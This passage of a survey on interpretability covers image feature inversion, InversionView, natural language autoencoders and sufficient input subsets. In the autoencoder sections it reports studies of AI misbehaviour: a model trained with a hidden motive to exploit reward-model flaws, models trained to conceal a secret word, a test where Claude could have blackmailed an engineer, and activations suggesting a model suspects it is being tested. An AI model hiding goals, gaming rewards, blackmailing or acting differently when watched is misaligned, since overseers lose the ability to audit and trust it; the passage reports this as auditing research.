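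Both copies' representations of ordinary photographs produced recognisable images of the right object. When the input was a stylised photograph, the ordinary copy's samples no longer showed the object, but when it was only a patch of texture, they consistently showed whole objects of the matching class. The copy trained on stylised images could turn a sketch into a realistic picture of its subject.

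The contrast is easy to see and supports the texture hypothesis. But the images need careful interpretation, because for this experiment the researchers generated them with BigGAN, which was already trained to produce ImageNet objects. When a patch of fur leads to a complete animal, the representation contained something that pointed to that animal, but BigGAN filled in the body.

### Comparing newer encoders

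These methods date from when convolutional networks dominated image recognition. More recent work applies them to transformers, and often to encoders, networks that turn images into features for other models to use. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares two encoders with the same architecture and size, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of its input, and it was trained partly on its own outputs.

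The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs, using squared error as Dosovitskiy and Brox had. They did this at four input sizes, from 224 by 224 to 512 by 512 pixels. They then reconstructed photographs left out of the training set and used two other encoders, CLIP and a larger SigLIP2, to measure how similar each reconstruction was to its original.

SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions at every size, according to both judges. The largest p-value in the 16 significance tests was 0.00022, and most were far smaller. These values show that the difference is real, but not how large it is. CLIP's agreement is important because a SigLIP2 judge might favour the details that SigLIP2 encodes. The paper attributes the difference to the training objectives, though the training data also differed somewhat, with SigLIP trained on English text and SigLIP2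 on many languages.

Larger inputs also gave better reconstructions, which is useful to know when choosing an encoder for a task that depends on fine detail. This would be hard to learn from heat maps, because an encoder has no single decision for them to explain.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also used the decoder to test an idea about how SigLIP2 stores colour. From 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, they calculated one matrix Q that turns the features of the original into those of the copy:

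f* = Qf, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition preserves the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them. The second means that applying Q twice restores the original features, just as swapping the colours twice restores the photograph. When Q was applied to the features of new photographs, the decoder produced pictures with red and blue swapped, although its training had not included such edits. The encoder therefore keeps colour in a regular form that a simple operation can change.

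In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) also found a difference in colour between images reconstructed from two models. They trained a small decoder for each stage of a network and ran the decoders in sequence from the chosen stage back to the pixels. When they recoloured the objects in a scene, reconstructions from the object detector DETR shifted back towards typical colours, while those from the classifier ViT kept the new ones.

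The paper concludes that DETR turns colours into prototypes. A more cautious reading is that DETR's features leave the colour uncertain and the decoder, trained on ordinary scenes, fills in the usual one. Either way, DETR has lost information that ViT keeps, and someone looking at the recoloured scene would have no reason to suspect the loss.

### When the model's view looks like the original

In many modern networks the loss is much harder to see. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct photographs from the last detailed feature map of each of three classifiers. Reconstructions from the older ResNet50 had the right content and layout, but often the wrong colours and textures. Those from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the originals down to fine details, although nobody had trained these networks to preserve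 those details.

*LongCat-Next*, a paper on a model that handles images as discrete tokens, offers an explanation. *LongCat-Next* (2026) points to residual connections, which add each block's result to its input instead of replacing it. With z₀ as the first encoding of the image and F<sub>l</sub> as the calculation in block l, the final representation is

z<sub>L</sub> = z₀ + F₁(z₀) + F₂(z₁) + … + F<sub>L</sub>(z<sub>L−1</sub>)

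The first encoding is still one of the terms, so low-level detail can pass through the whole network even if no block uses it.

This weakens the case for showing the model's view at such layers. If the reconstruction looks almost the same as the photograph, people learn little about the decision from it. The layer keeps the detail, as the word counter's list keeps "the" and "a", but the rest of the model may never use it.

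Choosing a later layer should help, since it keeps less irrelevant detail, but later layers are also harder to decode. Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 photographs from each classifier's features and ran the classifier on the results. When they used the detailed feature map, the classifier's first choice stayed the same for 63% of the reconstructions from ResNet50, 76% from ConvNeXt and 81% from SwinV2. The classifiers average this map over all positions before choosing a label. When the researchers used the averaged features instead, the figures fell to 22%, 18% and 23%.

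The classifier receives only the averaged features, so they contain all the information it uses to make its choice. The low figures must therefore come from the generator, which failed to put that information into its pictures. The method's pictures were least reliable at the layer closest to the decision.

How closely a sample resembles the original image is a poor guide to whether it matches the target representation. Perera and colleagues drew five samples for each representation in five recent networks, then ran the networks on those samples. The average cosine distance between the sample's representation and the target was 0.041 for DINOv3 but 0.591 for Swin, an earlier relative of SwinV2, even though both networks' samples looked about equally close to the originals.

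Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a reconstruction of the whole image mixes the effects of every layer with the decoder's own expectations about photographs. They measured the loss one layer at a time instead. For small patches of a layer's input, they calculated how much of the variation a simple linear decoder could recover from that layer's output:

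R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

They did this for nine convolutional classifiers. Across the layers that combine neighbouring positions, R² fell from about 1 at the first to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the classifiers. In MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for phones, it fell only to 0.66. Where a layer compresses its input, these figures are lower bounds, because more powerful decoders recovered more.

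Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's learned weights with random ones. The random layers lost information too, since a layer with fewer outputs than inputs usually has to drop some. Training reduced this loss in some architectures and increased it in others. So if a feature varies across Rombach and colleagues' samples, the model has lost it, but we need a comparison with an untrained network to show that the model learned to ignore it.

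## The case for reading out what a language model represents

An image decoder can output the average of all the matching photographs, and the blur gives an idea of what the model lost. But nobody can read the average of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so a readout of a language model has to be either a set of whole texts that the model represents alike or a description of what it represents. InversionView, by Huang and colleagues, produces such texts, while natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce descriptions. Both are most useful when an activation contains something the prompt doesn't show, such as a count or a planned rhyme.

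### Sampling texts with similar activations

InversionView samples from the ε-preimage, the set of texts whose activations lie within ε of the original input's activation z:

B = {x : D(Φ(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here Φ(x) is a candidate text's activation and D is the distance between two activations. In several experiments Huang and colleagues measured distance relative to the size of the original activation:

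D(z′, z) = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

The word counter represents "Dog bites man" as the counts (1, 1, 1), a vector of length √3, or about 1.73. Adding "the" or dropping "dog" changes one count by 1, a relative distance of 1/1.73, or about 0.58. With ε = 0.1, the ε-preimage contains only the six orderings of the three words. With ε = 0.6, it also contains "the dog bites man" and "bites man", so a reader might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't count the word "dog".

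The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so nobody can test them all. Huang and colleagues therefore train a decoder, a second transformer that receives an activation and generates texts that might have produced it. The decoder learns to reproduce the original input, so they add noise to the activation and make the decoder's choices more random to get a wider range of texts. They then run every candidate through the original model and count only those whose activations lie within ε of the original activation.

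The check can't reveal matching texts that the decoder never proposes. If a decoder wrote only about dogs, an activation that encoded only that the text was about some animal would appear to encode dogs. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues listed the possible inputs and confirmed that the samples were representative. They also tried to write counterexamples to their conclusions, but these always fell outside the ε-preimage.

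### Following a count through a small model

Huang and colleagues' letter-counting transformer has two layers. Given "vzzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 7, because v occurs seven times before the bar. The model answered 99.53% of the test inputs correctly. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for this model, so a candidate's activation could differ from the original activation by at most a tenth of the original activation's length.

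In one example, the model has to count the g's in a text, and the answer is three. In the first layer, the g after the bar collects information from the earlier g's. Partway through that layer, every text in the ε-preimage has g as the letter to count, but some contain four g's, so the activation doesn't yet encode the count precisely. By the end of the layer, only texts with three g's remain.

In the second layer, information moves from the letter to the colon, where the model has to produce its answer. The matching texts there still have a count of three, but their questions are about c, m and other letters, since the answer depends only on the count.

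The activation keeps a trace of the letter, but whether a reader sees it depends on ε. For an input with five m's, a strict threshold at the colon left only texts that asked about m or t. A looser threshold also admitted texts about other letters with the same count. At both thresholds the texts were roughly as long as the original, so the activation also held information about length. Huang and colleagues argue that changing ε changes the level of detail but not the basic conclusion. That seems right here, but someone who saw only the looser sample would think the letter was completely gone.

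They also checked that the model's answer depends on this route. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from a run on a second input into a run on the first and see how the output changes. Here the second input differed by one letter before the bar. Patching the first layer's output at the letter after the bar accounted for the entire shift towards the second input's count, and then patching the second layer's output at the colon added almost nothing. When they patched the colon first, it accounted for the entire shift. So the count reaches the answer through the letter and then the colon. A heat map could have highlighted the letters that mattered, but it couldn't have shown that the model had turned them into a number.

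### Finding the cause of an error

The same method explained the mistakes of a small transformer that added three-digit numbers with 98.01% accuracy. Just before the model writes the first digit of the answer, its activations encode the digits in the hundreds place and whether the tens produce a carry, but they don't consistently encode the carry from the ones.

The carry from the ones affects the first digit when the tens add up to 9. In 256 + 347, the ones add up to 13, the carry raises the tens from 9 to 10, and the hundreds become 6. A model that misses the carry from the ones would start its answer with 5. Huang and colleagues found that missing this carry accounted for all of the model's mistakes. A heat map over the two numbers could at most have shown that the ones had little influence. The engineer would still have had to work out why this mattered.

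Looking only at the closest matches can be misleading. At the plus sign, the nearest texts began with nearly the same digits as the original, so the digits were technically recoverable from the activation. But the largest distance between any two inputs at that point was only 0.0184, so any threshold above that admits every possible input. Replacing the activation with its average had almost no effect on the answer, so the model wasn't using the digits there.

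Huang and colleagues compared their readings of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with an earlier analysis of 26 of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The readings differed from that analysis on only three heads. The largest model they tried had 1.5 billion parameters. They acknowledge that reading samples is laborious when there are many activations to inspect, and that training the decoder requires relevant texts.

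### Describing an activation in words

For a long prompt to a modern model, a reader would have to compare many candidate prompts to find what they share. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have a model describe the activation instead. Their autoencoder compresses the activation into English and then reconstructs it from the English text.

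It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the model, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, R, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages and outputs a list of numbers. Training tries to minimise the squared distance between those numbers and the original activation h:

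‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that brought the reconstructor's output closest to h.

No one has to tell the verbalizer what an activation means, so the method can bring up things researchers hadn't thought to ask about. But nothing in the formula requires the description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries of text snippets. They got these summaries by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each snippet. A penalty in later training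 keeps the verbalizer close to this style.

To measure how well the activations survive the trip through English, they use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average of all activations. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries, and by the end it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

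A good score doesn't show that people can learn anything from the descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five further tests. In each, they knew some of what an activation should contain and checked whether the descriptions included it. Results improved over training in all three models, though some gains were small. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on classification questions. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are therefore useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that people learn more from a description than from the original input.

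### What the descriptions revealed

Evidence of that kind comes from cases where the original input doesn't contain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, descriptions of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they had predicted. A heat map over the first line could not have shown the planned word, because that line didn't contain it.

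In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if the model represented the user as not really an English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

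Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent audited the model and succeeded if it identified the motive behind these habits. Auditors with an autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Those without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

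This is a clear advantage, although the auditors still failed in most runs. The autoencoder helped them connect the habits to the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Its success also depended on the layer, since the descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

The researchers had made the verbalizer from a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's weights also contained information about the supposed flaws. This hardly matters to an auditor, who wants to find out by any means what the model has learned. It matters more to someone who wants to know what a particular activation encodes, because the connection may have come from the verbalizer's weights and not from the activation.

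### Candidate inputs and descriptions

For the word counter, InversionView could return "man bites dog" as a match for "dog bites man", and a reader could work out that the model ignores order. A verbalizer might output "a report of an animal attack", which is easier to read but includes an inference that the word counter never computed. A large language model may well have computed it, in which case the description would be more informative than a list of similar sentences. However, a reader can't tell from the description alone whether the inference came from the model or the verbalizer.

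*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports a test of two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT, which had to answer questions such as which currency a country uses, based on a model's activations. An ordinary copy of the model answered the same questions using the text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this copy and LIT both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. Success on such questions therefore doesn't show that a method has revealed anything beyond the text. In another experiment, the verbalizer, the model that puts the activations into words, knew facts that the model under study did not, and it made up answers from its own knowledge.

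Natural language autoencoders reduce this mismatch by using a copy of the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer can't easily draw new conclusions, since it receives only one activation and not the whole prompt. They are still seriously concerned that the verbalizer could describe things the activation doesn't encode.

The problem is harder when a description concerns the model's beliefs. In a safety test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer but chose not to. One description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though Claude had written nothing like this. Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in 26% of the problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The descriptions also showed more or less suspicion, as expected, when researchers strengthened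 or weakened the model's internal signals of being in a test.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that it need not be a belief. An activation that encoded only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to these manipulations in the same way. InversionView couldn't show whether the activation encodes a belief either, but it would return a set of test-like prompts for the reader to interpret.

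### False statements in the descriptions

Readers can check a description's claims about the prompt, and many of them are false. In the rhyme example, the descriptions quoted lines that weren't in the prompt, including one about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions of ordinary text into separate claims and compare each with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the text never mentioned.

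These figures cover only statements about the text. Statements about the model's reasoning could be wrong just as often and are harder to check. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes, giving little weight to single claims, and confirming important findings with another method. This advice has some support, since claims that appeared at several positions in a text were more likely to be true.

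The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training, although one might expect training to remove them because they seem useless for rebuilding the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their usefulness by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy.

The word counter shows how a false description can get a perfect score. Suppose its verbalizer always writes "cat scratches child" for the counts of "dog bites man", and the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase back into one "dog", one "bites" and one "man". The rebuilt activation matches the original exactly, even though the prompt contains no cat. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a good score shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

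Later experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. Researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The two ended up explaining almost the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68. But a language model that judged their claims accepted only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's, down from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the second's.

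Training did remove useless material. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The false summaries may have worked because nearly all of them still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is important for rebuilding the activation. The researchers also trained a version to quote the last 64 tokens. It scored 0.67, and its descriptions often matched the text's theme or tone but got the details wrong. So very different descriptions can get nearly the same score.

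### Why training tolerates false claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on single claims. The procedure changes one claim in a description to a false alternative and leaves everything else alone. If r is the quality of the rebuilt activation, the claim's contribution is

Δr = r(original description) − r(description with the claim changed)

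Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had a score, r, of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims, and changing a claim lowered r by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected r, but hiding the description's content words ruined the score. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the description's gist.

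Dingeto found that most of the specific facts were missing from the activation. Training on detailed summaries had taught the verbalizer to write details, and it kept writing them even when the activation contained none. This fits the finding of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that themes are more reliable than details.

Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial models, where the exact contents of each activation were known. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes like the cat in the word counter example. The descriptions contained false words that the reconstructor relied on. The score depended on 53% to 89% of these words with the original reconstructor, and on 8% to 23% with one trained separately.

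Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French caused only small losses. This makes a code based on unusual wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one based on false facts, because translation preserves a false claim such as "cat scratches child".

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify a further weakness in the formula, which can fail to reward true information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and that the reconstructor must guess a point u at distance 1 from the origin. Its squared error for an activation h is

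‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

Without a description, the four possible activations cancel out, so any guess has an average error of 2. The description "the activation is horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four. But the remaining two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), also cancel out, so the average error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the copy is about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose (1, 0). The description now reduces the error, so training rewards the verbalizer for writing it.

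### How useful the descriptions are

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, published a demonstration of Anthropic's autoencoders for two open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warned the demonstration's users about false claims and asked researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game. Lek and colleagues later proposed measuring separately how much people can work out from a description and how many of its claims the text supports. In their tests, other language models did the judging. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

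| Model described | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Retrained with the same method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |

The descriptions were still informative, since a language model given only a description from one of the released autoencoders picked the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Flow-NLA had fewer unsupported claims and was about equally useful overall, but most of its claims still lacked support.

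In the three retrained models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the rebuilt activations improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is unclear whether better rebuilt activations generally come with more false claims.

These percentages may also overstate the errors, because a claim counts as "unsupported" whenever the text doesn't state or imply it. If a model wrongly suspects that a user is Russian, a correct description of that suspicion would count as unsupported. Descriptions are more informative than the original input when they report conclusions the model drew, but these are also the hardest claims to distinguish from invention.

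A better test uses a fact that researchers know is in the model but not in the prompt. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models altered through training to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models. Further training on such differences improved the results, including on altered models not used in that training. This is good evidence that descriptions can convey information from inside a model, at least when researchers have an unaltered version to compare it with.

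It is harder to learn from the descriptions why a model behaved as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked AI agents to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents that could consult an autoencoder did no better than agents with only the transcript. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour. But when the change did alter the behaviour, they stated that the first caused the second in only 0.6% of cases.

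## The case for marking on the original what is lost or not needed

A reader of a reconstruction or a verbal description has to trust the second model that produced it. Other displays use the original pixels or words. Some remove everything the model does not need, and others mark where it has lost information.

### Finding a sufficient subset

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of input parts that alone keeps the model's confidence above a threshold. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *What made you do this?*. Let x<sub>S</sub> be the input with every part outside the set S masked, and let τ be the threshold. Then S must satisfy

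f(x<sub>S</sub>) ≥ τ

and no smaller set within S may do the same.

Testing every possible set would take too long, so the method uses backward selection. It tries masking each remaining part in turn, then leaves masked the one whose absence keeps the score highest. It repeats this until it has masked everything, then restores the parts in reverse order until the score reaches τ. It doesn't stop masking when the score first drops below τ, because the score may rise again after it masks more parts.

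The program then masks this subset and searches the rest of the input for another, repeating this until what remains no longer reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 2, it finds three subsets for the word counter in "Dog bites man, man bites dog". Each "bites" is a subset by itself, and the other four words, worth 0.5 points each, form the third. A heat map would colour those four words faintly, and few readers would guess that together they can trigger the flag.

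Carter and colleagues tried the method on networks that predict how reviewers rate a beer's aroma. When they used the same number of LIME's top-ranked words instead, the score often fell well short of the threshold. Backward selection has an advantage in this test because it searches for the property that the test measures. Still, the result shows that the highest-ranked words in a heat map often can't produce the decision on their own.

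The subsets also revealed a difference between two networks that performed about equally well. For one of them, "delicious" or "very nice" was enough to predict a good aroma, although a reviewer could use either phrase to describe the taste.

### Accuracy on 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. In each image they kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection masked last, about 51 out of 1,024, and masked the rest. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly.

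| Network and input | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.48 | 94.76 | 93.27 |
| Original network, random 5% | 9.98 | 10.08 | 10.02 |
| New network trained on selected 5% | 92.49 | 94.96 | 92.60 |
| New network trained on random 5% | 50.25 | 51.27 | 53.66 |

The original networks did almost as well on the selected pixels as on whole photographs, and were slightly more confident on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images averaged 19.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

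Backward selection chooses pixels that preserve the network's own prediction, so the networks' high scores are less surprising than they look, though it is surprising that so few pixels are enough to produce them.

For ImageNet's larger photographs, the original procedure would have needed about 4 billion runs of the model per image. The researchers therefore used gradients to rank the pixels and masked 100 at a time. On average, 9.14% of an image was enough for the classifier Inception v3 to reach at least 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds.

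Many of these pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies only on such patterns, a faithful explanation should show them, however nonsensical they look. A method that favours what people expect to see could convince users that the model works as intended. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility supports this. Carter and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they already suspected. Displaying only the ruler would expose that mistake. But the argument applies only if the model relies on the displayed pixels, and a subset of pixels can be sufficient for a decision without the model relying on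 it.

### Whether the pixels carry real evidence

To check whether the selected pixels merely trigger a quirk of one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels of the training images and tested them on the selected pixels of the test images. The new networks scored about as well as the original ones, as the table shows. The researchers conclude that the pixel subsets are real statistical patterns in the data.

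According to *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), this kind of control has a weakness because a retrained classifier can infer the class from the locations of the masked pixels alone. Suppose a program always kept the top left pixel of a cat photograph and the bottom right pixel of a dog photograph. A new network could then tell cats from dogs perfectly without using any colours.

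*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formal condition for avoiding this. If y is the label and ζ is the program that selects the features, there is no label leakage when

p(y | x<sub>S</sub>, ζ selected S) = p(y | x<sub>S</sub>)

Knowing that this program selected the features must not reveal more about the label than the features themselves do. Backward selection may well break this condition, because it starts from the class that the original network predicted, including on the test images.

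In Carter and colleagues' results, ResNet20 scored 92.52% on full images, but 94.88% when it was trained and tested on pixels selected with the more accurate ResNet18. ResNet18 fell from 95.17% on full images to 92.53% on pixels selected with ResNet20. In both cases, the network trained on the selected pixels ended up close to the accuracy of the network used to select them. The simplest explanation is that the selection passed on that network's answers, including its mistakes.

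Random pixels can't leak answers in this way, so they give a cleaner test. New networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels still classified about half the images correctly. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels and 77.2% for a standard network on full images. So a small random share of the pixels holds a lot of information about the class. However, the standard network scored only 0.75% on the random pixels, so a network trained on full images can't necessarily use that information.

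The subsets also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on them. ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own. Alternatively, backward selection may find combinations that happen to trigger one network but play little part in how it classifies whole photographs.

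In another test, the ResNets trained on selected pixels scored only about 21% on full images. Carter and colleagues point out that full images are very unlike the networks' training data. That is fair, but the same problem affects their main experiment, in which networks trained on full images had to classify nearly empty ones.

### Several subsets for one decision

In "Dog bites man", the word "bites" is sufficient for the decision, but the word counter also added points for "dog" and "man". A sufficient subset leaves out evidence that the model used but did not need. A necessary subset is one whose removal would change the decision. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats finding the two as separate goals and notes that finding either exactly is NP-hard, so in practice researchers have to approximate.

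The choice among sufficient subsets can change what a reader concludes. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "tennis racket". Two small regions that overlap the racket are each enough for that label, with a confidence of about 0.23, and so is a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only a region with the racket would think the classifier was working properly.

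Returning a collection of subsets, as the 2018 method does, partly addresses this objection. Carter and colleagues prove that masking the whole collection always takes the score below the threshold, so no other sufficient subset can lie entirely outside the collection. But the subsets in a collection never overlap, so the method leaves out many alternatives. If a text is the word "dog" repeated five times, any four of the words reach the word counter's threshold, but the method reports only one of the five possible sets of four.

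In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) show users several alternative explanations at once. They divided each image into 49 patches and looked for small groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. For 80% of the ImageNet images they tested, ten patches or fewer were enough, and they found an average of about two separate groups per image. Their display arranges up to three groups in a graph and shows how far the confidence falls as more patches are removed.

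They then showed people two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one the classifier would be more confident about. People with the graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, while those with one of two kinds of heat map got 5.4 and 5.3, close to guessing. The questions suited the graph, since it already showed the effect of covering parts of the image, but the heat maps came from the same model and photographs. People took longer to read the graph. When the researchers showed only the sufficient groups, without the graph of what happened as patches disappeared, scores fell significantly.

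The search method also affects where the subsets lie. On the same CIFAR-10 photographs, Carter and colleagues' faster, gradient-based search favoured pixels near the edges, while their original search did not. They correctly reply that all of the subsets are sufficient, because both searches check every subset against the model. But since a subset's position depends partly on the search, it is weak evidence of where the model finds its information in the full image. The search may also partly explain the pixels along the borders of the ImageNet photographs.

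Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used a different search, which tests large blocks and then divides the useful ones. They report that the subsets it finds are almost always inside the object or overlap it. Across the 15 ImageNet classifiers they compared, the average subset covered 5.4% of the image for the very large EVA Giant and 23.9% for Inception V3.

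Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that they had slightly larger subsets. Carter and colleagues' criterion required a fixed level of confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues' only required the label to stay the same. Until someone resolves this conflict, the size of a subset is an unreliable sign that a prediction is wrong.

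### The masked image as an unusual input

A photograph with 95% of its pixels missing is out-of-distribution, so the model's response to it may be little evidence of how the model handles ordinary photographs. Deletion and insertion tests have the same problem.

Carter and colleagues (2018) reply that they replace each missing part with its average value, which shouldn't lead to any noteworthy decision. Filling the gaps with values from other examples changed the predictions by about the same amount, so the results don't depend heavily on which of the two replacements they use. But an image filled with either would still be an unusual input for the model.

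Kelly and colleagues accept that nearly all their masked images are out-of-distribution. They think a model that classifies these images sensibly copes well with such inputs, and suggest that models with large subsets cope less well. If so, the difference between EVA Giant's 5.4% and Inception V3's 23.9% may partly measure tolerance of masking, and doesn't show that EVA Giant uses less of an ordinary photograph. Shitole and colleagues also found that blurring the hidden patches gave smaller sufficient groups than blacking them out, probably because black patches create false edges.

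### Keeping the simplest image that preserves the output

Rate-distortion explanations simplify a photograph by keeping as few components as possible while preserving the model's output. They can remove components such as fine texture, which is less crude than removing whole pixels. The name comes from data compression, where the rate is the amount of information kept and the distortion is the damage done. Ordinary image compression tries to preserve how a picture looks rather than a model's output.

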